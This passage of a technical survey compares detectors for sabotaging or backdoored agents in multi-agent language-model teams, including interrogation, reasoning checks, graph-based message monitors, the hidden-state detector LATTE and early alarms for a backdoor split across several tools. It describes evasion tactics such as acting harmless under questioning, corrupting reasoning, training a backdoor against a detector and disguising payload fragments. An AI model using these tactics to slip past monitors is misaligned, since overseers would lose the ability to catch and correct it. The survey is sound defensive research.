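The deviation formula could miss an agent that deceives from its first message, because the agent could receive a low baseline for honesty and never move away from it. In the example, the agent started with a neutral profile, and the detector compared its later score with the team's average, which the formula doesn't include. That comparison fixes this problem, but it could also make an honest agent look suspicious when it disagrees with a mistaken majority.

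### How many saboteurs the detector caught

The developers tested detection on general-knowledge questions. They compared HEXACO with two other personality models, the Big Five and the Myers-Briggs types (MBTI). These are averages over the four kinds of sabotage, in percent. The first number in each cell is the share of saboteurs caught, and the second is the share of flagged agents that really were saboteurs:

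| Structure | HEXACO | MBTI | Big Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 67.5 / 77.6 | 60.6 / 72.2 | 55.3 / 69.9 |
| Decentralised | 65.9 / 78.6 | 59.7 / 72.8 | 54.4 / 70.4 |
| Layered | 69.7 / 80.1 | 63.1 / 72.4 | 55.9 / 70.3 |

The differences between structures are small enough to be noise. HEXACO's lead over the other two models is more consistent, but this may be because only HEXACO has a dimension for honesty, honesty-humility, and its instructions tell the judge to lower that score when an agent deceives. The developers did not test a judge that scored deceitfulness alone.

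Execution delay was the hardest type of sabotage to detect (56% to 64% of saboteurs caught), and suboptimal fixation was the easiest (74% to 78%). Open attacks were easier still to detect, and in centralised teams the detector caught up to 95% of agents that stated invented facts or had *PsySafe*'s dark personality in their prompts.

The developers did not report a false-alarm rate. Their HEXACO percentages are consistent with 80 saboteurs and 12 to 16 wrongly flagged agents in each condition. If every saboteur had two harmless teammates, the false-alarm rate would be 7.5% to 10%. A rate that high would be a serious problem where attacks are rare. Suppose one agent in 100 is malicious, and a detector catches 70% of malicious agents but flags 8% of harmless ones. About 92% of the agents it flags would then be harmless.

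Under suboptimal fixation, removing a suspected agent restored about 10 percentage points of accuracy in several tests of knowledge and arithmetic, but it lowered coding success in all three structures, probably because the team lost a worker. Keeping the agent and giving it guidance instead raised coding success by 2 to 4 points.

### An independent test of the interrogation

Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Moderation by Interrogation*, ran AgentXposed with its published prompts in a different setting, a simulated social network where some agents secretly promoted products, pushed a political line or tried to obtain credentials. AgentXposed caught about 47% of the malicious agents and flagged 24% to 25% of the harmless ones. The model used as its judge did better overall when it only read a post and named the most likely intent. The agents and the judge were small open models,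 so AgentXposed might do better with a stronger judge. On a second dataset, of simulated social-engineering conversations, AgentXposed slightly outperformed this simpler method.

The Reid-style questions added little when Al-Lawati and colleagues tested them in their detector, Bot-Mod. The overall score was 0.638, compared with 0.637 for random questions and 0.610 for no questions. Three questions that the researchers designed themselves brought the score to 0.736. The first is an unexpected question about how the agent decided what to post, the second asks for details that the moderator can check, and the third confidently claims that the agent has a hidden goal and invites it to correct the claim.

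Bot-Mod also reads the answers differently. Instead of asking a judge whether an answer sounds honest, it calculates how probable the answer would be from an agent with each of five intents, one harmless and four malicious. After answer $k$, its belief in intent $t$ becomes

$$P_k(t) \propto P_{k-1}(t)\,\exp\!\big(\beta\,[\bar{\ell}_k(t) - \mu(t)]\big)$$

Here $\bar{\ell}_k(t)$ is the answer's average log probability per token under that intent, $\mu(t)$ is the usual value for answers to that question, and $\beta$ sets how much each answer counts. With the paper's value of $\beta = 15.4$, an answer roughly doubles the odds of secret promotion against harmless participation if its average log probability is 0.05 above $\mu(t)$ under secret promotion and equal to $\mu(t)$ under harmless participation.

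Bot-Mod caught 58% to 67% of malicious agents and flagged 7% to 9% of harmless ones. Al-Lawati and colleagues also tested it on agents told to behave harmlessly if a moderator questioned them. In the communities used for calibration, this instruction raised Bot-Mod's detection rate from 67.2% to 70.6%, but lowered the rate for a judge reading answers to the same questions from 63.9% to 52.6%. A sudden claim of innocence apparently persuaded the judge, but it did not resemble an ordinary participant's answer. However, Bot-Mod can only choose among its five intents, so it would misclassify a new kind of sabotage even if it flagged the agent.

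### Checking whether the reasoning supports the answer

PeerGuard looks for a contradiction inside an agent's response. A backdoor often works as a shortcut from the trigger to a fixed answer, so the reasoning may still lead to the right one. Suppose the question is how much 12 pens cost at three for £2, and the options are A (£6), B (£8), C (£9) and D (£12). A poisoned agent might respond:

> Twelve pens make four groups of three. Four times £2 is £8. Answer: C.

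A second agent doesn't need to know about the backdoor to see that the reasoning supports B.

Fan and Li (2025), in *PeerGuard*, tested this with two agents. Both answer a question using a template that makes them set out their reasoning in numbered steps. Each then checks the other's response for a contradiction between the steps and the final answer. The backdoor was a hidden instruction to choose option C whenever a rare string appeared in the question, and it worked in 92% to 99% of triggered cases. For comparison, Fan and Li kept the mutual check but replaced the template with a short request to think step by step. These are the percentages of triggered responses that the check flagged when one of the two agents was poisoned:

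| Question set | GPT-4o: short request | GPT-4o: PeerGuard | Llama 3 70B: short request | Llama 3 70B: PeerGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.8 | 79.7 | 58.6 | 84.8 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 39.3 | 86.2 | 74.6 | 86.4 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 55.2 | 94.9 | 76.9 | 96.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 71.2 | 90.9 | 71.2 | 91.7 |

Another baseline, which used automatically generated examples of reasoning, caught only 14% to 49%. PeerGuard flagged clean agents in 0.5% to 7% of cases.

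The check worked about as well when both agents were poisoned, with detection rates of 77% to 97%. The backdoor changed the letter an agent chose, but the agent could still spot the same mistake in its partner's response. Two agents with the same altered model file might therefore expose each other, although Fan and Li did not test that. They planted the backdoor through prompts, and a model trained on poisoned examples might not contradict itself so plainly. They also tested only teams of two and multiple-choice questions.

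### When the reasoning supports the wrong answer

PeerGuard depends on a poisoned agent still being able to reason normally. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) states a similar assumption, that a backdoored agent keeps its analytical abilities and can explain its reasoning. Its defence, ReAgent, checks whether an agent's actions match its thoughts. According to the survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), ReAgent also reconstructs the user's instruction from those thoughts.

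An attacker can avoid the contradiction by corrupting the reasoning too. The poisoned agent in the pen example could add an invented £1 fee, reach £9 and choose C. Its answer would then follow from its reasoning, and only an agent that checked the facts would find the error. *Critical-CoT* (2026) studies backdoors that insert a false step into the reasoning.

Defenders can respond by checking every step of the reasoning for consistency, as the verifier in *TraceGuard* (2026) does. In its tests, an attacking model could rewrite a corrupted explanation up to 20 times, using the verifier's verdicts as feedback. This made simpler verifiers substantially less effective. The full method held up better but still missed some attacks.

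None of these checks is well suited to the saboteurs that AgentXposed targets. An agent practising suboptimal fixation gives reasons that support its recommendation, and execution delay may leave both the reasoning and the answer correct.

### A dormant backdoor under questioning

All these detectors need a compromised agent to write something different from what a clean one would, and a backdoored agent may not do that until its trigger appears. Fan and Li also gave poisoned agents questions without the trigger. Averaged over the four question sets, PeerGuard flagged 4.0% of the poisoned GPT-4o agents' responses and 2.6% of the clean agents'. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 3.3% and 2.5%. A defender would need a very large number of questions to identify the poisoned agent from differences that small.

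Like the *PsySafe* questionnaire, interrogation should miss a chat template that adds its instruction only after a trigger, or a collective backdoor that needs cues from other agents. However, AgentXposed was tested only on agents that were malicious throughout.

The defenders' best reply is that they can keep checking agents while the team works. PeerGuard doesn't need to find the backdoor in advance if it catches the first triggered answer before the team uses it. AgentXposed's comparison with a baseline may even detect a triggered trait better than a permanent one, since the agent would behave honestly while the judge set the baseline. That advantage is untested, and a check after each message, like the police agent's, could come too late to stop a tool call.

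### Whether personality scores mean the same thing for models

Much recent evidence counts against using human personality questionnaires to test language models. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in 12 open models and found that the two did not match. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) made the comparison closer by turning questionnaire statements into matching situations. Across 25 models, the models' self-descriptions were still a poor guide to their behaviour.

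*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* found a useful link between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour for narrow questions asked during the same conversation, but almost none for the Big Five personality traits. For the Big Five, only one of 88 combinations of model, task and trait showed a statistically significant link in the expected direction. Giving models a persona made their self-descriptions more consistent across conversations, but did not make their behaviour match.

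*Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) tested HEXACO more directly. It repeated the kind of analysis that produced HEXACO, using simulated agents instead of people, to see which personality words grouped together. Three of the six groups were highly consistent, with values of 0.91 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The other three had negative values, so their words did not measure one common trait. One of the consistent groups was about dishonesty, which is encouraging for AgentXposed, but its words overlapped very little with those of HEXACO's honesty-humility dimension.

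AgentXposed rates what an agent does and never asks it to fill in a questionnaire. Defenders can argue that these ratings only need to separate saboteurs from honest agents, whether or not models have personalities. Contreras offers some support. Human raters and language model judges agreed moderately about models' behaviour (a correlation of 0.51), although the models' self-reports barely matched the human ratings. But on responsiveness, one of the study's five traits, the judges' ratings correlated much more strongly with the models' self-reports (0.53) than with the human ratings (0.18). A judge's ratings may therefore match a model's self-report even when human raters disagree, which is a weakness in a detector that questions agents and has another model assess their answers.

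Rating behaviour also doesn't solve the problem of stability. AgentXposed treats a change in scores as suspicious, but a harmless agent's scores could change when it moves from planning to criticising another agent's plan. The developers kept every agent's role fixed and acknowledge that changing roles would require a baseline that adapts. But if the baseline adapts too readily, a saboteur could change its behaviour slowly enough to stay below the threshold.

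## Detecting compromised agents from messages and hidden states

Interrogation adds messages and depends on how the suspect answers. Other detectors monitor the team's ordinary work, without questioning agents, and flag those that deviate from the normal pattern. G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and INFA-GUARD use only the agents' messages. LATTE uses the model's hidden states, so it can flag a backdoored agent that still behaves normally.

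### Agents as nodes, messages as edges

A message-based detector uses the graph that describes the topology, with agents as nodes and the messages between them as edges. A text embedding model turns each response into a vector (a list of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A graph neural network then updates each agent's vector using what the agent received from its neighbours. In simplified form, one update is

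$$h_i^{\text{new}} = f\Big(h_i,\ \sum_{j \to i} g(h_j, e_{ji})\Big)$$

where $h_i$ is agent $i$'s vector, $e_{ji}$ represents the messages from $j$ to $i$, and the network learns the functions $f$ and $g$ during training. After two updates, an agent's vector also reflects agents two links away. The detector turns the final vector into a suspicion score.

The links can provide evidence that a single message doesn't. Suppose four agents say that a bridge opened in 1937 and one says 1957. The odd answer might be an honest mistake, but if the other four switch to 1957 over the next two rounds, the graph shows whose messages came before the switch.

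### Training on labelled attacks

In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such a detector on conversations in which they knew which agents were the attackers. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and between a fifth and all of the possible links between them were present. The attackers argued for wrong answers, passed on harmful tool instructions or repeated false records from their memory.

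After each round, G-Safeguard estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and cuts the outgoing links of those it flags. A flagged agent can still read messages, but the others no longer hear from it. These are the percentages of agents that gave wrong or malicious responses in a star of GPT-4o mini agents:

| Attack | Before discussion | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
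|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, common sense | 29.1 | 48.8 | 29.1 |
| Wrong answers, general knowledge | 18.7 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| Wrong answers, mathematics | 12.9 | 19.6 | 9.6 |
| Harmful tool instructions | 2.7 | 40.2 | 3.6 |
| False memories | 10.5 | 13.8 | 11.4 |

Wang and colleagues call this measure the attack success rate, but it also includes ordinary mistakes, which is why the first column is well above zero. G-Safeguard mostly kept the discussion from raising this rate.

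After training on teams of eight, G-Safeguard also reduced the share of misbehaving agents in a team of 65 from 50.8% to 11.5%. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku agents faced harmful tool instructions, more of them misbehaved with G-Safeguard (24% to 29%) than without it (17% to 26%) in all four topologies tested.

### Training on normal conversations only

A defender rarely has labelled examples of the next attack. *BlindGuard* describes a detector that trains only on normal conversations and makes its own anomalies by adding noise to some agents' response vectors:

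$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \alpha\,\|x_i\|\,u$$

Here $x_i$ is the original vector, $u$ is a random unit vector, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the noise relative to $x_i$. For each agent, the detector combines the agent's own response with the average of its neighbours' responses and the average for the whole team. Training pulls normal agents' combined vectors together and pushes the noisy ones away. In use, the detector treats the agents least similar, on average, to the others as the most suspicious.

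BlindGuard flags the three most suspicious agents and cuts their links. Every experiment had three attackers, so this number was always correct. On a team with no attackers, the same rule would cut off three harmless agents. A working system would need a suspicion threshold instead of a fixed number, and the results don't show how many false alarms that would cause.

The developers measured detection with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attacker gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless agent. A detector that guesses scores 50%. G-Safeguard scored between 94% and 100% on attacks of the kind it had trained on. BlindGuard scored between 60% and 94%. It exceeded 80% in only 11 of the 24 combinations of task and topology with GPT-4o mini, although the developers say it did so in most cases.

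BlindGuard's advantage over G-Safeguard appeared when the attack differed from the one G-Safeguard had trained on. G-Safeguard's AUC on memory attacks fell from about 95% to between 60% and 64% when it had trained on prompt attacks instead, while BlindGuard's stayed between 73% and 79%. Among agents connected in a chain, 9% misbehaved after three rounds with BlindGuard, compared with 19% with G-Safeguard.

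Tests by other researchers support BlindGuard less strongly. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) applied it to agent-based recommender systems and found that it moderately reduced user-side contamination in most settings.

According to *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026), G-Safeguard and BlindGuard both assume that harmful and harmless messages have clearly different embeddings. That assumption may not hold when a compromised agent writes like the others but changes one crucial fact. Consistent with this, BlindGuard's AUC on mathematics was only 60% to 76%, perhaps because a wrong solution uses much the same language as a right one.

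### Attackers and the agents they persuade

Agents that an attacker has already persuaded may go on repeating the error after the attacker is cut off. Zhou and colleagues call an agent infected if nobody attacked it directly and it resisted at first but later gave in. In one experiment, they stopped the attackers after one round. After three rounds, the share of misbehaving agents was higher than when they also treated the infected agents, by 30% for tool attacks and 11% for memory attacks.

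The detector INFA-GUARD uses each agent's latest response, the change since its previous response and the average of its responses so far. It uses the same three features for the messages on each link. From these it estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected, so training requires labels for both attackers and infected agents.

INFA-GUARD also uses the fact that an infection has to come from a neighbour. During training, each agent $i$ adds a penalty of

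$$P_{\text{inf}}(i)\,\Big(1-\max_{j} P_{\text{atk}}(j)\Big)^2\Big(1-\max_{j} P_{\text{inf}}(j)\Big)^2$$

where $j$ runs over its neighbours, and $P_{\text{atk}}$ and $P_{\text{inf}}$ are the two estimated probabilities. If the detector gives an agent an 80% chance of infection but none of its neighbours more than a 10% chance of being either an attacker or infected, the penalty is $0.8 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.9^2 \approx 0.52$. If one neighbour has a 90% chance of being an attacker, the penalty falls to about 0.006.

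The system replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of the least suspicious harmless agent, including its model, role, memory and tools. Infected agents stay, but a language model removes the harmful content from their replies. This keeps all the links between agents in place. Copying an agent suits a team of equals answering the same question, but in a software team it could replace a poisoned reviewer with a second coder.

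These are the percentages of misbehaving agents after three rounds in randomly connected teams:

| Attack | GPT-4o mini: none | G-Safeguard | INFA-GUARD | Qwen3-235B: none | G-Safeguard | INFA-GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, common sense | 59.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 | 79.3 | 26.3 | 13.4 |
| Wrong answers, general knowledge | 41.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 | 58.3 | 22.7 | 20.0 |
| Wrong answers, mathematics | 18.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 11.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
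| Harmful tool instructions | 67.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| False memories | 38.3 | 18.0 | 6.1 | 44.0 | 13.3 | 8.7 |

INFA-GUARD helped most against tool and memory attacks on GPT-4o mini. Zhou and colleagues found that removing its repair step worsened the results more than removing any other part, so much of the gain probably comes from how the system treats flagged agents.

In the same tests, AgentXposed, the detector that questions suspected agents, barely helped on common sense tasks. With GPT-4o mini, 49% to 55% of agents still misbehaved, depending on whether AgentXposed guided or removed the suspected ones. The Inspector, which corrects messages before passing them on, worked well with GPT-4o mini (26.9% misbehaved) but barely helped with Qwen3 (76.3%).

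### LATTE: an unusual change of state

Xiao and colleagues designed LATTE to defend against their own backdoor, which activates when a poisoned agent receives cues from enough other agents. Each message may look harmless, so LATTE examines how the hidden state of the agent's model changes as it reads the messages. The hidden state is a vector that the model computes at each layer.

Just before an agent responds in round $t$, LATTE records the hidden state $h_t$ at the end of the agent's input and subtracts the state from the previous round. It does this in five layers, scales each difference to length one and joins the differences into one vector, $v_t$. It then standardises each coordinate, using the mean and standard deviation from clean conversations, to get $\tilde{v}_t$.

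The clean conversations also show which directions these changes normally take. Principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions in which data vary most, selects the eight main ones. The score is the length of the part of the change outside those directions, divided by the length of the whole change:

$$s(v_t) = \frac{\|\tilde{v}_t - U_r U_r^{\top}\tilde{v}_t\|}{\|\tilde{v}_t\| + \epsilon}$$

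The columns of $U_r$ are the selected directions, so $U_r U_r^{\top}\tilde{v}_t$ is the part of the change that lies along them. The tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. LATTE flags an agent when

$$s(v_t) \geq \tau, \qquad \tau = Q_q(\text{clean scores})$$

where $Q_q$ is a high quantile. In the standard setting, $q = 0.999$, so 99.9% of the clean scores used for calibration lie below $\tau$.

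Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates and clean changes lie along the first. One agent's standardised change is (4, 0.5). Its length is about 4.03 and its component outside the clean direction is 0.5, so the score is $0.5/4.03 \approx 0.12$. Another agent's change is (3, 4). Its length is 5 and its component outside the clean direction is 4, so the score is 0.80. If the threshold is 0.30, LATTE passes the first agent and flags the second. A change of (0.3, 0.4) would also score 0.80, because the score depends on the direction of a change, not its size.

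After a first anomaly, the system quarantines the agent, withholding its response from the others but still letting it take part in the final vote. The system releases the agent if its next change is normal, and permanently isolates it from both the conversation and the vote if that change is also anomalous. An agent's first response has no earlier state for comparison, so LATTE could not stop a harmful tool call made at that point.

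With an active backdoor, Xiao and colleagues' system permanently isolated an average of 69% of benign agents across three question sets when it used the hidden states themselves, compared with 3.5% when it used changes in hidden states.

### How the defences compared

Xiao and colleagues tested LATTE and four other defences on teams of eight agents, half of them poisoned. ONION deletes words to which a language model assigns low probability. In their setup, AutoDefense uses GPT-4o mini to judge the messages after the run. The table gives the team's accuracy after the backdoor activated. For comparison, a clean team scored 0.76 on CSQA.

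| Defence | Special information or access | CSQA | Average of six question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ONION | None about the attack | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| AutoDefense | None about the attack | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| G-Safeguard | Training labels that revealed the attacker's target answer | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| BlindGuard | The number of poisoned agents | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| LATTE | Clean conversations and hidden states | 0.73 | 0.78 |

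On CSQA, LATTE leads BlindGuard by two questions out of 100, which could easily be chance. Its lead on the average across the six sets is more convincing, especially because G-Safeguard and BlindGuard had information about the attack that a defender would normally lack. G-Safeguard still did better on school mathematics, with 0.90 against LATTE's 0.82.

Teams with G-Safeguard and the clean team may have been tested on different samples of questions. On general knowledge, teams with G-Safeguard scored 0.88 before the backdoor activated, while the clean team scored 0.73, and a detector is unlikely to improve a team that much.

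ONION failed because the cues read like normal English. About 65% of them survived its editing, although it altered 62% of benign agents' messages.

The number of attackers probably made BlindGuard less accurate. It flags agents that differ from the rest, but four poisoned agents that agree with one another are no more unusual than four benign ones. On CSQA, it identified the poisoned agents less accurately after activation than before, even though their behaviour had become much worse.

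### What LATTE reacts to

When Xiao and colleagues ran clean and backdoored models on matched conversations, LATTE flagged every change in the backdoored model and none in the clean one, whether there were few cues or many. LATTE therefore doesn't detect when a backdoor activates, but it has an advantage over questioning, which reveals little while the backdoor is dormant.

LATTE could also be reacting to any model that differs from the one used for calibration. Xiao and colleagues checked this with a clean model from a separate training run. LATTE led to permanent isolation in 2.3% of cases when calibrated on one other clean model, and in 0.5% when calibrated on two. This is reassuring, but all three models learned the same tasks. A team that uses differently fine-tuned models for its planner and coder would be a harder test.

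LATTE was also less reliable against backdoors that Xiao and colleagues had trained by ordinary fine-tuning. It permanently isolated 65% of these poisoned agents on CSQA and 31% on school mathematics, compared with all of those with the more precise backdoor. The less precise backdoors were easier to notice in testing, however, because they activated too early.

In larger teams, LATTE mostly stopped the attack from spreading. With 16 agents and ten rounds, it restored accuracy to between 0.80 and 0.85 on five question sets. It made little difference on StrategyQA, where benign agents gave the attacker's answer 37% of the time with LATTE and 35% without it.

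### False alarms and disagreement

Xiao and colleagues tested whether LATTE, which detects unusual behaviour, isolates agents simply for disagreeing. In clean teams, they found 254 cases in which an agent's previous answer differed from the most common answer among the others. LATTE permanently isolated the agent in one of these cases (0.4%), compared with 1.5% of cases in which the agent had agreed with the others. Agents that changed their answers triggered flags about as often as those that did not (3.9% and 4.4%).

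So there is no sign that LATTE penalises ordinary disagreement, but clean agents rarely disagreed, and the test included no agent assigned to challenge the others. The exact isolation rates should also be treated with caution, because two of the OpenBookQA results are hard to reconcile. The disagreement test reports permanent isolation in 7.9% of cases of agreement, while another table for clean teams reports none among correct responses, even though most responses were correct.

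Temporary false alarms were much more common than expected from the threshold. With a quantile of 0.999, about one clean change in 1,000 should trigger a flag. In clean test runs, the system withheld 4.4% of correct responses, and on OpenBookQA it withheld 8.8%. The test conversations must have differed somewhat from those used for calibration. The teams lost no accuracy, because seven other agents were answering the same question. A missing message would matter far more in a team with only one coder.

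### Weaker results with tools

LATTE did less well when the backdoor made agents call the attacker's tool. These are the percentages after activation, from 20 cases on each benchmark:

| Defence | InjecAgent: poisoned agents flagged | Benign agents flagged | Attacker's tool used | AgentDojo: poisoned agents flagged | Benign agents flagged | Attacker's tool used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 75 | – | – | 34 |
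| G-Safeguard | 58 | 0 | 49 | 9 | 0 | 24 |
| BlindGuard | 45 | 55 | 20 | 33 | 68 | 3 |
| LATTE | 66 | 9 | 14 | 53 | 8 | 25 |

On AgentDojo, LATTE flagged 53% of poisoned agents and 8% of benign ones, and poisoned agents still used the attacker's tool in a quarter of cases. BlindGuard nearly eliminated use of that tool, but it flagged 68% of benign agents, which would be unacceptable in most working systems. Withholding a message limits its influence on other agents but doesn't necessarily stop the sender from acting.

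### An attacker who knows about the detector

LATTE works only if a poisoned model's internal changes look different from a clean model's, and an attacker could train the backdoor to keep them similar. Xiao and colleagues tried this on general-knowledge questions by adding a penalty for high LATTE scores to the backdoor's training. The poisoned agents then never gave the attacker's answer, even after receiving enough cues. Because the attack failed, the test is little evidence about whether a better one could evade LATTE, and Xiao and colleagues offer no guarantee against an attacker who adapts.

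LATTE also needs clean conversations from the same kind of task and team. If a developer switches to a different model or task, normal changes may start to look anomalous, and the developer would have to recalibrate LATTE. It is difficult to ensure that the conversations are clean if the only available copy of a model is the suspect one.

### Models reached only through an interface

Developers who use a hosted model through an interface normally see its text but not its hidden states, which rules out LATTE. They can use G-Safeguard, BlindGuard or INFA-GUARD, all of which researchers have tested on hosted models such as GPT-4o mini. G-Safeguard suits a team that faces known attacks and has labelled examples of them. INFA-GUARD needs more labels but can also correct agents that an attacker has persuaded. BlindGuard is the better choice when a developer has only normal conversations, provided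 that attackers are a minority and the developer replaces the fixed number of flags with a tested threshold.

An outside attacker would find it hard to alter a hosted model's weights, and is more likely to use role prompts, memory or tools, the routes used to test these three detectors. Altered weights are a greater concern with downloaded models, where the developer can read the hidden states that LATTE needs.

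## Detecting a backdoor divided among several agents' tools

Detectors that flag individual agents work only if a compromised agent differs from the others. *Collaborative Shadows* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't require any agent to differ. Fragments of a harmful program reach the team through several agents' tools. No agent ever holds the whole program, and every agent can keep doing its job normally.

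The attack plants a fixed action, such as copying private data, rather than a trait. It is also a useful test of monitoring, because a monitor that follows a whole run might detect something that checks of single steps miss. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives a simpler example. A monitor that judges each step separately would allow an agent to read an internal document and to send an email, since each is safe alone, but an agent that reads a document containing credentials and then sends an email can leak them.

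### Why the success rates differ so much

In October 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported that the attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the set of tasks. They tested Qwen3-30B, GLM-4.5-Air, Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 in teams where a manager agent divided each task among specialised agents. The attack barely affected the teams' ordinary work. For example, teams using GPT-4.1 completed 95% of the database tasks with or without it. Zhu and colleagues did not test any defences.

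In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues rebuilt the attack in July 2026 to find out how early a monitor could catch it. In their version, the harmful program executed in only 43.6% of the runs in which at least one fragment arrived.

The choice of models probably explains much of the gap. Fernandez Arias and colleagues used five open models with 3 to 35 billion parameters, so their largest model was about the size of the smallest one in the original study. Success rates varied by model from 14.5% to 72.1%, and the larger models were generally more vulnerable.

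A weaker model can make the attack fail by skipping a tool call. The rebuilt version had four fragments, each delivered by a different tool call, and the attack needed all four. If the agents made each call independently with probability $q$, the attack would succeed with probability $q^4$. A success rate of 43.6% corresponds to $q \approx 0.81$, and 95% to $q \approx 0.99$. A moderate difference in how reliably agents call their tools could therefore explain most of the gap, although neither study measured this directly.

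The attack's success rate also varied with the tools. Fernandez Arias and colleagues used two environments, one with a staff database and one with weather, news and geography services. The attack succeeded in 36.3% of injected runs with the database and 51.2% with the other tools. For one model, the rates were 19% and 84%.

Zhu and colleagues also added a harmless-looking subtask to the user's request so that the right agent would call the right tool. With the original requests, the attack almost never succeeded, even though the tools were still poisoned. The attacker must therefore control the request as well as the tools, which makes the attack less practical than its 95% success rate suggests.

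On a harder set of tasks, the attack success rate fell to between 51% and 77%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability, since a team that can't finish its main task is unlikely to complete the added subtask. That may explain the overall drop, but it does not fit the differences between models, because Gemini 2.5 Pro got the most ordinary tasks right (72%) and had the lowest attack success rate.

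### Raising an alarm before the run ends

Fernandez Arias and colleagues recorded 2,082 runs, averaging 14 steps each. In 1,101 of them, no fragment arrived. In another 553, at least one fragment arrived but the attack failed, and in the remaining 428 the harmful program executed. They call a run unsafe only if the program executed, so the 553 failed attacks count as safe.

Their detector reads a shared log of all the agents' thoughts, actions and tool results. After each step it calculates 22 statistics about the text so far. A classifier that combines many small decision trees then turns these into an estimated probability, $p$, that the run is unsafe. The alarm goes off at step

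$$N^* = \min\{N : p(x_1, \dots, x_N) > \tau\}$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the steps so far and $\tau$ is the threshold. If the estimates after the first three steps are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60, and the threshold is 0.5, the alarm goes off at step 3.

In this attack, the harmful program can't run until the agents have finished, so an alarm at any point while they are working is early enough, provided that the system can block later processing of the agents' records. If an attack ran its program before the agents finished, the alarm could come too late.

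The detector was at first trained only on complete runs, although in use it had to judge incomplete ones. These were the results at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Successful attacks flagged | Median steps left | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99.3% | 5 | 10.3% |
| 0.75 | 95.6% | 4 | 6.2% |
| 0.90 | 84.8% | 2 | 2.8% |

In an October 2026 revision of the study, Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained the detector on partial runs instead. It flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, with a median of 12 steps left in the run. Since the average run has 14 steps, the alarm usually came very soon after the first fragment.

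The detector flagged almost no successful attacks before the first fragment arrived, because until then an attacked run looks the same as a clean one.

### False alarms on clean runs and on failed attacks

The revised detector has two very different false-alarm rates. It flagged 1.1% of the runs without fragments, but 27.6% of all safe runs. The number of runs of each kind shows where the difference comes from. (The counts of flagged runs are calculated from the published percentages, so they are approximate.)

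| Kind of run | Runs | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fragments | 1,101 | 12 | 1.1% |
| Fragments arrived, attack failed | 553 | 444 | 80% |
| Attack succeeded | 428 | 426 | 99.5% |
| All | 2,082 | 882 | 42% |

About 456 of the 1,654 safe runs (27.6%) triggered alarms. Only 12 of those alarms came from runs without fragments, and the other 444 came from failed attacks. Of all 882 alarms, 426 (about 48%) came from successful attacks, and 870 (about 99%) came from runs that carried fragments.

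The detector would interrupt 1.1% of runs when nobody is attacking the team, and it flags 27.6% of runs in which the harmful program never executes. An alarm on a failed attack is useful to a defender who wants to find poisoned tools, because the same tool may succeed next time, but it is an error for a defender who wants to predict which runs will end in harm.

The monitor in *StepGuard* (2026) makes a similar distinction, reporting separately whether a source of risk is present and whether the run is unsafe. A run can be safe even when a source of risk is present, for example when an agent reads a malicious instruction and ignores it.

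Some false alarms are probably unavoidable if a detector warns early, because it reacts to the first fragment before it is clear whether the other three will arrive. The version trained on complete runs gave later warnings but flagged fewer safe runs. At the 0.5 threshold, about 71% of its alarms were for successful attacks, compared with 48% for the revised detector.

The 99% figure also depends on how common attacks are. Fragments arrived in 47% of the study's runs, a rate no working system would have. If they arrived in one run in 1,000, the revised detector would flag, out of 100,000 runs, about 89 of the 100 that carry fragments and about 1,100 of the 99,900 that don't. Only about one alarm in 13 would point to a poisoned tool. If each alarm stopped the team's work, even a 1.1% false-alarm rate could be disruptive.

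### What the detector responds to

The fragments in the original attack were easy to notice because they made tool results longer and gave them an unusual mix of characters. In an early test with ten simple statistics, the average length of a tool result accounted for about 60% of a classifier's decisions. The 22 statistics in the main detector leave out length but still capture the unusual mix of characters.

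Fernandez Arias and colleagues therefore made a second version of their data, in which the fragments resembled ordinary writing, and left the length statistics out of the detector. With both cues removed, detection of successful attacks fell to 44.4% (about 190 of 428) for a detector that reads the whole run so far, and to 30.4% (about 130) for one that reads only the current step.

This gap of 14 points is the study's best evidence for monitoring whole runs. With the original fragments, reading one tool result worked as well as reading everything, because each fragment looked suspicious even though it didn't reveal what the full program would do. Monitoring the whole run helped only when the fragments were harder to spot, and even then it missed more than half of the successful attacks.

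The study also reports a much better result for the disguised fragments. The detector trained on complete runs flagged 98.6% of successful attacks at a fixed threshold of 0.5, even without length statistics. The lower figures probably come from a stricter limit on false alarms, since the paper says its fixed-threshold rates are higher than those obtained under a false-alarm budget. However, the median alarm came at step 12, compared with step 7 when the detector could use length, and only 22.3% of the attacks were flagged before the last fragment arrived.

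The disguised data also has weaknesses. Fernandez Arias and colleagues edited the recorded logs without running the agents again, so it is unclear how agents would have reacted to the altered text. Tool results with disguised fragments were still about a third longer than clean ones, and a more careful attacker could try to hide that difference too.

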